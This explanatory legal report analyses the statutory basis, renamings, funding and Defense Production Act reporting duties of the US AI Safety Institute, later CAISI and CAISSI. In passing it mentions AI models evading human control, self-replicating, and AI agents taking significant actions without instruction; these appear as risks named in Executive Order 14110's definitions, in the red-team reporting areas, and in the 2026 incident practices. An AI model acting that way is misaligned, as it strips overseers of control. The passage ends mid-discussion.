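# The Legal Basis of the US AI Safety Institute

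## What the institute was, and the legal terms needed to judge it

The US AI Safety Institute was a small government office that tested artificial intelligence (AI) models and wrote guidance on measuring their risks. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards laboratory. Congress passed no law creating it. The office still operates under another name, and its legal basis has been in dispute since its first year.

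The US AI Safety Institute (the institute) had that name from November 2023 until June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump ordered agencies that September to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the institute's new name on 12 October.

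### What the office does

NIST's web page for the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists six tasks. CAISSI works with the rest of NIST on security guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of adversaries and tracks the adoption of foreign systems. It searches adversaries' systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour. It coordinates testing with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. It represents the United States abroad against regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

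The office has so far produced test results, test questions and guidance documents. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Some were pre-deployment evaluations, which are government tests of a model before its public release, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions and the first benchmark from its partnership with the office, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The same month CAISSI and two security agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without being instructed to, as The Vanguard USA reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. On 24 November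 the office asked for public comment on a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help that a system gives a user beyond what that person already knows.

The office is small for a job of this breadth. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and reported that it had no permanent director and that the head of NIST was filling in. The office is part of NIST, which answers to the Secretary of Commerce, so it is not legally independent, although the Associated Press called it an independent division of the Commerce Department. In practice, it may now also report to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to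 a White House office.

None of this work involves the power to command companies. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) described NIST as a "nonregulatory agency", and the description fits the office too. The Associated Press contrasted the office with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards. CAISI cannot prescribe equivalent standards for AI, and it can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access.

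President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI security did not change that position. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain frontier models (the most capable ones) for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* noted that the order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. Members of Congress have introduced a bill to make reviews compulsory.

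### Where an agency's powers come from

They took that route because a federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. Unlike a private laboratory, which may run any test the law does not forbid, a government laboratory needs a law that permits the test, though the permission can be very general.

NIST's main source of legal authority is the NIST Act (15 U.S.C. 271 and following), its organic statute, the law that sets out what the agency may do. Section 22A of that act (15 U.S.C. 278h-1) deals with artificial intelligence. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* traces the agency's AI work to two recent acts of Congress. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs NIST to develop a framework for reducing the risks of AI systems and to support technical standards for trustworthy AI. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directs it to set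 up testbeds (controlled environments for trying systems out) and to carry out research and testing on AI-enabled cybersecurity.

NIST lists executive orders separately from these acts, and with good reason. An executive order is a directive from the president to officials within the executive branch, requiring them to take or stop some action, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains. Most of what such an order can do for an agency like NIST is tasking: an instruction to use powers that the agency already has. Because NIST may write guidelines, a president can tell it to write one on a given subject by a given date. The president cannot, by the same means, give NIST a power to fine developers who ignore the guideline. When a later president revokes the order, the instruction lapses and the statute stays as it was. (Some orders draw on powers that the Constitution gives the president directly,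 mainly in foreign affairs and military command. Those have little to do with a civilian laboratory's ordinary work.)

Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which introduced the "super intelligence" wording, is a useful example. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* carried the full text. The order requires agencies to use the new term, as far as the law permits, in correspondence, websites, reports and other "non-statutory documents". Because the president could not rewrite the statutes, the order uses their definition, so for now "super intelligence" means whatever 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) defines as artificial intelligence. The order gave his science adviser 60 days to send him proposed legislation for any further changes. Its closing provisions leave agencies' legal authority intact, make the order subject to applicable law and available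 appropriations, and give no one a right to enforce it in court.

Lawyers who reviewed the order found that it did not immediately change the law. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) states that only Congress can alter the statutory definition, and Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* says that the order changes federal terminology but not which technologies federal law covers. NIST's powers over AI were therefore the same on 30 September as two days earlier.

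Congress usually gives powers to an agency or to its head, who then divides the work among laboratories, divisions and centres. An agency can therefore hold broad powers without a statute naming each of its offices. NIST's AI innovation lab, for example, dates from 2018, according to Bloomberg Government, at least two years before the older of the two AI statutes on NIST's list took effect. An agency can also perform a role before a statute assigns it. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reported that a House bill of November 2026 would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's existing responsibility for the security of the information technology sector.

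An office's legal basis therefore depends mainly on whether its parent agency has the power to do the office's work, not on whether a statute names the office. An agency head cannot give an office a power that the agency lacks.

### Authorization and appropriation

Congress grants permission and money through different kinds of law, and arguments about the institute have often confused the two. An authorization is a law that creates a body or programme, or that permits Congress to vote money for it later. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a sum for a stated purpose. An authorization may name a figure, say $50 million a year for five years, but the programme has nothing to spend until Congress passes an appropriation.

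Conversely, an office can have lawful funding even if no authorization names it, because Congress often appropriates a large sum to an agency for a broad purpose and leaves the agency to divide it. The agency must still spend the money within that purpose. A new agency head can change the share a predecessor chose for the office, but must respect any sum the appropriation act itself reserves for it.

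In political argument, "authorization" also tends to imply something like durability. Representative Lori Trahan used it that way in 2026 when she criticized the Super Intelligence Force, a coordinating group President Trump had just announced, for lacking a durable strategy backed by congressional authorization (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Her criticism is about how long the effort will last, and it can apply even to a lawful group.

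### Two claims and two kinds of fragility

In October 2024, when the institute was less than a year old, Paul Winfree argued in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* that it was unlawful because Congress had authorized neither its funding nor its existence. Winfree had been a director of budget policy in the first Trump administration. TechCrunch reported the same month that the institute could be wound down if a president repealed Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

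Winfree's title calls the institute a "regulatory agency," which is a poor description of an office that cannot give a company an order, but his charge about authorization does not depend on the label. That charge concerns legal power and, if correct, would hold under any president. TechCrunch's claim was about whether the institute would last, which was a real concern at the time. Donald Trump had pledged to repeal the order, and by December industry groups were pressing Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent, Bloomberg Government reported. Each claim could be true of some of the institute's activities and false of others, so it makes sense to examine the activities one at a time.

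An activity is legally doubtful if a court or an auditor might find that no statute authorizes it. Suppose a town's parks department, whose rules cover only parks and playgrounds, starts fining drivers for bad parking on the main street. Even if the department has the staff, the money and the mayor's approval, a driver who contests the fine has a good chance of winning.

A lawful activity is easy to end if one official or one company can stop it without action by Congress. A public library's Saturday story hour is similar. The library is clearly allowed to hold it, but it ends if the head librarian wants the room for something else or the volunteer reader stops coming.

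The federal government had a larger scare of this kind in 2025, when its system for tracking software vulnerabilities ran into trouble over a contract. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* on a proposal to put the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's role in that system into statute.

If an agency lacks statutory power for an activity, only a new law or a narrower activity can fix that. A long contract or money reserved in an appropriations act can make an activity harder to end. An activity of doubtful legality may still continue for some time, because courts hear complaints only from people the activity harms, and a company that volunteered its model for testing has little reason to sue over the test.

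### The four questions

Anyone who wants to know how secure one of the office's activities is needs the answers to four questions.

- Which statute permits it? The answer will often be a general grant of power to NIST, and the work then has to fit its terms. An executive order is not a sufficient answer for work of this kind, since it can only direct powers that exist already.

- What pays for it? The money may come from NIST's own appropriation, from another agency or from a partner that bears its own costs. Each source has its own conditions, and an activity with a sound statutory basis can still have a problem here.

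- Whose consent does it need? This varies more than one might expect, even within testing. To examine an unreleased model, the office needs the developer to hand it over. It needed no such favour for GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it. NIST lists an assessment of that model among the office's recent work.

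- Who can end it? The candidates include the president, the Secretary of Commerce, the director of NIST, a company that withdraws, and Congress. Ending can also be partial. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the office had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun in August to ask why reports on the safety of particular AI systems no longer appeared. Guidance documents continued to come out in October and November, so the halt seems to have covered test results and not everything the office writes.

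## Creating, renaming and redirecting an office inside NIST

The NIST Act does not mention the office under any of its three names. It lists what NIST may do, and most of the office's work fits that list, although a few of its international tasks fit badly. Because the act covers the work and the Secretary of Commerce may organize the department, the Biden administration could create the office without asking Congress. The Trump administration later used the same freedom to rename the office twice, change its mission, remove a director and stop it from publishing test results.

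### The general powers in section 272

NIST's general powers are in 15 U.S.C. 272, reproduced in Justia's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024). Subsection (b) authorizes the Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, "to take all actions necessary and appropriate to accomplish the purposes of this chapter", and lists 13 functions. Subsection (c) lists 32 activities that the Secretary may use to carry them out. NIST itself identifies these two subsections as its "programmatic authorities". (Where the act refers to "the Institute", it means NIST.)

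Several of the functions match the office's work closely:

- Paragraph (b)(8) covers methods for testing equipment and systems, including systems that the federal government uses. CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI systems when agencies buy them, according to NIST.

- Paragraph (b)(10) covers cooperation with other agencies, industry, foreign governments and international organizations in establishing standard practices and voluntary standards.

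- Paragraph (b)(11) covers advice to government and industry on scientific and technical problems. A report to another agency on what a model can do fits here.

Subsection (c) adds research on test methods for computers, support for software security, and the publication of data. Its last item permits other activities "similar to those specified" that the director considers appropriate.

Actions under these powers must serve the purposes of the act, which section 271 sets out, and the last item in subsection (c) covers only similar activities. According to the text on govinfo, the government's online publishing service, those purposes are strengthening the competitiveness of American industry, providing the measurements that underpin commerce and public safety, helping private initiatives to use advanced technology, and promoting cooperative research. The list includes public safety, which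 helps justify an office that studies dangerous capabilities, but it does not include diplomacy or intelligence.

We think the office may test particular products and report on them, though a strict reader could object that (b)(8) only permits NIST to develop methods for testing. A laboratory can hardly develop a test without trying it on real systems, and (b)(11) allows NIST to tell the government what it found. Congress has also given NIST more specific powers over AI.

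### Section 22A, clause by clause

Congress added section 22A to the NIST Act through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* quotes that act's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The definition has no threshold of size or capability, so it covers both frontier models and much simpler systems.

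The text of section 22A at govinfo mixes duties with permissions. NIST "shall" advance standards and guidelines for AI and support a framework for reducing its risks. The director "may" do most of the rest. The main clauses correspond to the office's work as follows:

- Subsection (b)(1) permits support for measurement research and best practices. The subjects it lists include security, control, resistance to adversarial attacks, and benchmarks for safety, and the director may add any other area critical to trustworthy AI. CAISSI's October 2026 practices for handling incidents fit this clause, as does its November draft on measuring uplift.

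- Subsection (c) required NIST to work on a voluntary risk management framework within two years and to update it periodically. NIST published the framework in January 2023, before the institute existed. The clause also covers practices for assessing AI systems and mitigating their risks, which is a fair description of the institute's later guidelines on the misuse of AI models.

- Subsections (b)(4) and (d) deal with standards. The first permits NIST to engage in developing voluntary standards, including international ones, and the second requires it to take part in developing standards for AI. CAISI's work on AI agents (systems that can act autonomously) is a clear match. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes plans to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security.

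- Subsection (g), which Congress added in 2022, permits testbeds, including virtual ones, that examine what may cause AI systems to fail or leave them open to attack. This is the closest that section 22A comes to describing the office's evaluations, such as its April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model.

- Subsection (b)(5) permits contracts and other agreements, including cooperative research and development arrangements. CAISI signed an agreement of this kind with OpenMined, a nonprofit organization, NIST reports.

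Outreach has a basis outside section 22A, which contains no outreach clause. NIST lists it among the duties that the 2020 act imposed. Examples of outreach include CAISI's request for information on the security of AI agents and its listening sessions on barriers to adoption. The remaining clauses of section 22A, on research datasets, data sharing and the documentation of training data, have little to do with the office.

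The director's power under subsection (b)(3) to support "one or more institutes" does not cover the US AI Safety Institute, despite the name. The clause refers to 15 U.S.C. 9431(b), which concerns research institutes that receive federal grants, not offices inside NIST.

NIST's work is more secure where the law says "shall" than where it says "may". NIST's own summary says that the 2022 act directs it to establish testbeds, but the testbed clause in section 22A says only that the director "may" establish them. The director could therefore close a testbed without breaking that clause, but stopping all of NIST's work on AI standards would make it harder to explain how the agency was meeting its duties.

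### The Secretary's power to organize the department

Two general sources of law let the Secretary of Commerce decide, for the most part, which office carries out a given function. The first, 5 U.S.C. 301, lets the head of a department make regulations for distributing and performing its business. The second, Reorganization Plan No. 5 of 1950, moved most functions of the Commerce Department's other officers to the Secretary and allowed the Secretary to assign them to any officer, agency or employee of the department. In practice the Secretary assigns functions through department organization orders, internal directives that describe each bureau and delegate authority to its head.

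The NIST Act implies that this power exists. Under 15 U.S.C. 278p, in the text at govinfo, the Secretary must notify four congressional committees at least 15 days before a "major reorganization" of NIST, defined as one that reassigns more than 25 percent of its employees. The section requires notice but not approval. Opening or closing an office as small as the institute would fall far below the threshold.

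Section 272 gives NIST's powers to the Secretary "acting through the Director". In 2007 Congress deleted words that had also let the Secretary act through other officials where appropriate. CAISI staff are said to have been reporting informally to the White House. A White House aide can ask for a briefing, but formal decisions under section 272 still belong to the Secretary and the director of NIST. The wording would also complicate any plan to move the office elsewhere in the department while continuing to rely on those powers.

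### Did Executive Order 14110 create the institute?

Winfree wrote that President Biden's order established the institute. NIST was more careful, writing in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing and* (2024) that the institute "was established following" the order.

The US AI Safety Institute came from a decision within the Commerce Department, although Executive Order 14110 provided the occasion and many of the institute's first tasks. The order does not name the institute. It assigns work to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, and NIST summarizes that work as guidelines, reports and the availability of testing environments. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in a speech two days after the order.

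The institute kept operating under its original name for more than four months after President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, which supports this reading. The repeal did not affect the Secretary's power to maintain the office, so closing the institute would have taken a separate decision.

### Winfree's case, and a reply to it

Winfree charged that Congress never authorized the institute. He also raised a concern about accountability in National Review, because large AI companies had just asked Congress to write the institute into law and he saw this as an industry choosing its own regulator.

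Winfree's legal argument can be made more strongly. Congress knows how to create a unit inside NIST, since the NIST Act has a section on a Fire Research Center. When Congress addressed AI specifically in the 2020 act, it gave NIST a list of tasks and created a national advisory committee, but not a safety institute. The administration then built one that had a national mission, dealt with foreign governments and obtained early access to commercial products. A company that wants good relations with Washington may treat advice from such an office almost as an order. On this view, an administration should not use general research powers to build an influential institution and leave Congress to approve it later.

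We think the institute needed no statute of its own, but the fact that it issued no binding rules is only part of the reason. NIST needs a legal basis even for work that gives nobody an order. For example, it could not lawfully run a travel agency for tourists, although the agency would regulate no one. The institute was lawful to the extent that its work fell within NIST's powers, and the Secretary could group that work in one office.

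Section 22A does not let NIST issue orders to AI developers. It describes the risk framework as voluntary and prohibits it from requiring specific technology products or services. If the institute had issued permits or penalties, Winfree's charge would have been correct for that activity.

His claim that the institute could not lawfully exist is much weaker. It depends on each office needing its own act of Congress, which is hard to reconcile with the Secretary's organizing powers or with a statute that requires only notice for very large reorganizations. Congress can name a unit when it wants to protect or direct one, as it did with the Fire Research Center, but this does not show that unnamed units are illegal.

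Winfree also wrote that the institute had no authorization from Congress to receive funding. Congress did not authorize funding for the institute by name, but Section 22A authorized appropriations to NIST for the work the section describes, at $85.18 million for fiscal year 2024 and $93.7 million for fiscal year 2025. The section did not authorize appropriations for later years, though its duties and permissions have no end date. Whether NIST used the right money depends on the appropriations acts.

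His remaining concern, about influence and accountability, seems to us a reasonable argument for closer oversight by Congress, but it does not establish that the office was unlawful.

### Activities at the edge of the NIST Act

The fit with the statute is looser for some of the office's international work. Three activities deserve a closer look.

The institute hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST reports that the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, has published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement. Paragraph (b)(10) of section 272 covers cooperation with other governments in establishing standard practices, and (c)(5) covers cooperation with foreign scientific institutions to understand technology in other countries. These provisions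 cover shared measurement practices and probably also joint tests with the British institute, at least where the two offices are comparing methods. Winfree described the institute's international purpose as coordinating AI regulation with other countries. We see no clause in the NIST Act that would let NIST negotiate common regulations, so the network's legal basis is strongest when it keeps to measurement.

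Representing American interests against foreign regulation, which the office's current list combines with ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards, is the most doubtful item on that list. NIST clearly may take part in international standards work, and the act's purposes include the competitiveness of American industry. But section 22A requires NIST's participation in AI standards to aim at standards that promote trustworthy systems and come from transparent, consensus-based processes open to all stakeholders. A NIST delegate can argue for an American proposal in such a process, but one who tried to secure dominance by keeping others out would be working against the statute.

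Lobbying a foreign government over its laws is further still from measurement. If the office gives technical advice to the American diplomats negotiating, (b)(11) probably covers it. If its own staff lead the negotiations, they would need another source of authority. The president's constitutional role in foreign affairs might supply it, since the president has wide discretion over who speaks for the United States. An auditor could still ask whether money Congress gave NIST for laboratory work was available for negotiations.

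The office also assesses "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' AI systems. Some of this is ordinary security work, such as searching a Chinese model for a backdoor, which fits the clauses on testbeds and security research. Political influence is harder to fit under the statute. Testing whether a model slants its answers toward a foreign government could count as work on bias, because section 22A directs NIST to support standards for testing AI applications for bias. The office is also assigned to track which countries adopt which models, which looks more like market or intelligence analysis. NIST might defend this tracking as technical information for industry or as advice to government, but its link to the statute is weaker.

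We know of no court or auditor that has ruled on any of these activities. Most of them don't harm anyone in a way that would support a lawsuit, so the doubts may never be settled.

### The new mission of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said he was acting under President Trump's direction. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security and said these standards would no longer limit innovators.

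The year before, NIST had described the institute's purpose as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced systems. The new mission statement did not include the word "safety". Under it, the office was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and to work on foreign systems, international competition and foreign regulation.

CAISI remained inside NIST, and voluntary agreements and model evaluations remained central. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That seems right for the testing work, but it understates how far the international role changed.

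The new instructions also affected the office's existing agreements with companies. In a May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, NIST says that earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect the Secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. None of this needed a new law, so a future Secretary could change the mission again in the same way or restore the old one.

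### The autumn 2026 renaming

The second name change followed Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026. NIST's general page on AI, first published in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* and was last edited on 30 September, the day after the order.

The name of an office is easy to change if no statute mentions the office. NIST itself was the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, and changing that name took an act of Congress because it was in the agency's statute. The September order applies only to "non-statutory documents", so section 22A still has the heading "Standards for artificial intelligence". If Congress had created CAISI by name, the order could not have changed the name in the statute.

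The order also left the office's existing commitments in place. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that agencies did not have to revise earlier contracts or grants.

Unlike the 2025 change, which gave the office new work, the 2026 change seems to have altered almost nothing but the name. The mission list now on NIST's website has the same six tasks as the 2025 list, in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 list twice named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner in standards work, and the current list refers to "NIST staff" instead. That may affect how work is divided inside NIST, but it doesn't change the office's powers.

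### The removal of Collin Burns

The administration has also changed the office's direction through its choice of leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that observers attributed the move partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked at Anthropic. These are press accounts, and we have not seen an official explanation.

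No statute creates the post of CAISI director, so none sets a fixed term or limits the reasons for removal. Unlike the director of NIST, the CAISI director does not need Senate confirmation. The government can therefore fill the post quickly and remove its holder just as easily.

Chris Fall, who had led the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites* describes him as the third head of the office to leave in about a year. The administration gave no reason for his departure. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. This causes no legal difficulty because he already exercises NIST's powers as its director, but he also has the rest of the agency to manage.

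An administration can also leave the office in place and give work to others. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across agencies. The Commerce Department was a named participant but CAISI was not, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

### The halt to published assessments

Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. A month earlier the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. CAISI continued to test models.

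The halt did not cover guidance such as the incident practices and the draft on uplift. These documents explain how others can do something and do not report how a particular company's model performed.

It is less clear whether the halt covered model assessments. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, and NDTV mentioned the assessment in July as already public. CAISI may have published it in the second half of June, just before the halt took effect, or the halt may have exempted Chinese models, whose weaknesses the administration has less reason to keep quiet. The available dates don't show which is correct. NIST's news list also includes joint work by CAISI and the British institute, apparently from between May and October 2026, so some technical results may have appeared during that period too.

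The halt in publishing data was probably lawful. Under section 272(c)(27), the Secretary "may" publish data that are important to industry or the public and not available elsewhere, but is not required to. Guidance has somewhat firmer protection, because under section 22A NIST "shall" advance guidelines for AI. Guidance has continued while data publication has stopped, which is consistent with this difference, although we have seen no evidence that the administration drew the line for that reason.

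Congress has a stronger claim to the information than the public does. Under 15 U.S.C. 278i, the director of NIST must keep the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee "fully and currently informed" about all its activities. The section has no exception for unpublished assessments, so the two committees have a good basis for requesting the test results.

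## Guidelines and reporting duties under Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 gave the Department of Commerce two jobs with different legal foundations. NIST had to write voluntary guidelines for AI developers, and the Secretary of Commerce had to require developers of very large models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. NIST could continue the guidelines because it did not need the order to write them. The reporting duty ended, although the revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, the statute behind it.

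### The tasks in section 4.1

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023) contains the full text of the order. Section 4.1(a) gave the Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to complete the five tasks below. The deadline was therefore 26 July 2024, the day NIST released its July documents.

| Clause | Task | Response |
|---|---|---|
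| 4.1(a)(i)(A) | A companion to the AI risk management framework for generative AI | Generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1), July 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(i)(B) | A companion to NIST's framework for secure software development, covering generative AI and dual-use foundation models | NIST SP 800-218A, July 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(i)(C) | An initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating harmful capabilities, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity | Continuing evaluation work, with no single document |
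| 4.1(a)(ii)(A) | Guidelines for assessing and managing the safety and security of dual-use foundation models | *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), drafts of July 2024 and January 2025 |
| 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | Testing environments, in coordination with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation | Dioptra, a free software package for testing models, July 2024 |

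The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of these tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

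The generative AI profile is the broadest of these documents. It describes 12 risks, from help with chemical and biological weapons to false statements that a system presents as fact, and suggests about 200 actions that organizations can take. NIST AI 800-1, which came from the institute itself, is narrower. It advises developers on how to anticipate the misuse of a model, measure that risk, protect the model from theft and decide whether the risk is low enough for release. The institute had only a first draft by the deadline and published a second on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation.

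Other sections of the order gave Commerce related work. NIST had 180 days to begin working with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen. The Secretary had 240 days to report on methods of labelling and detecting AI-generated content. NIST also worked on a plan for American engagement in international AI standards.

None of these guidelines bound a developer, and NIST's power to write them came from section 22A.

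### The reporting duty in section 4.2

Section 4.2(a) was compulsory. It gave the Secretary 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown an intent to develop one. The company had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training work, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attacks;

- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and how the company protected them;

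- the model's results in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

The order left the exact thresholds to the Secretary but set interim ones. The duty covered any model trained using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second and whose machines had sufficiently fast connections. A cluster of exactly that size would take between eleven and twelve days at full theoretical speed to reach the main threshold for models, though real training runs are less efficient and would take longer.

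The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls and surveys industries important to defense, managed the reporting. According to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the president had delegated the relevant powers to Commerce in Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and Commerce had passed them on to BIS. BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Boak (2024) reported the new requirement three days later in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

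The survey was a one-time exercise, but in September 2024 BIS proposed to make the reports quarterly, with each covering the past quarter and the company's plans for the next six months. A company that fell below the thresholds could have stopped reporting only after filing seven quarterly statements that nothing had changed. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models. For clusters, it raised the minimum network speed from the order's 100 gigabits per second to 300. BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

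Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules for cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models. Those provisions relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and on a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015, so the dispute over the Defense Production Act does not affect them.

### How NIST's guidance fed into the reports

Section 4.2(a)(i)(C) required developers to report results from red-team testing "based on guidance developed by NIST" under section 4.1. The guidance was voluntary, but through this clause it would have influenced what companies had to report to BIS.

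The clause does not expressly require a developer to run any test. If NIST had recommended a test of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, the most natural reading is that a developer could have declined to run it. A developer that ran the test would have had to report the result.

Until NIST developed its guidance, developers had to report any red-team tests they had conducted in four areas: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. NIST AI 800-1 was still a draft in January 2025, so this interim list probably mattered more in practice than NIST's guidance.

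This link gives some support to Winfree's description of the institute as regulatory, because the institute would have helped decide the content of mandatory reports if the arrangement had lasted. But BIS would have been the agency requiring those reports, under a statute that gives NIST no powers.

### Could the Defense Production Act compel the reports?

The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act because it had no AI statute suited to the purpose. As of June 2025, Congress had still passed no law granting broad powers to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress enacted the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government obtain what it needed for national defense, and has since considerably widened the Act's definition of national defense.

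The order cites the act as a whole. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a July 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the relevant provision was probably section 705, because the order's phrase "information, reports, or records" closely follows the section's wording. BIS confirmed this in its September proposal.

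#### What section 705 permits

Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, and inspect records, premises and property. A person who willfully refuses to comply can face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government must keep information confidential if a company asks it to, unless the president decides that withholding the information would harm the national defense.

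The power is limited to information necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering the act, though the president has discretion in judging this. Since 2003 the section has expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The government must also define the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand and make sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data. The data requirement could matter more now than in 2024. If CAISI already receives a developer's test results under a voluntary agreement, the developer could argue that BIS should get them from CAISI.

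#### The government's case

BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that dual-use foundation models could make these products much better. It said the government therefore needed to know who was building such models, whether they were reliable enough for defense work and whether an enemy could disable or steal them. BIS said it also needed to know about dangerous capabilities so it could prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used them.

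We think this case is stronger for some reports than for others. Questions about who owns a model, how much computing power a company has and what it plans to build are close to those in an ordinary industrial survey. Questions about reliability and security also fit, because the Pentagon cannot depend on a model that fails or that someone has tampered with.

Collecting the results of tests for whether a model can help with biological weapons is harder to justify in this way. Those results mainly show whether a commercial product is dangerous to the public, and are weaker evidence of whether industry can supply the armed forces. On the day BIS issued the survey, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that companies would have to share their safety data for government review. A critic could cite that remark as evidence that the purpose was safety oversight. The government could reply that the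 act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and critical infrastructure protection.

#### The Institute for Law & AI's assessment

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups questioned this use of the act. Twenty states raised the issue in comments to NIST. Critics argued that the act concerns production and gives no power to restrict it, and that AI did not present a national emergency.

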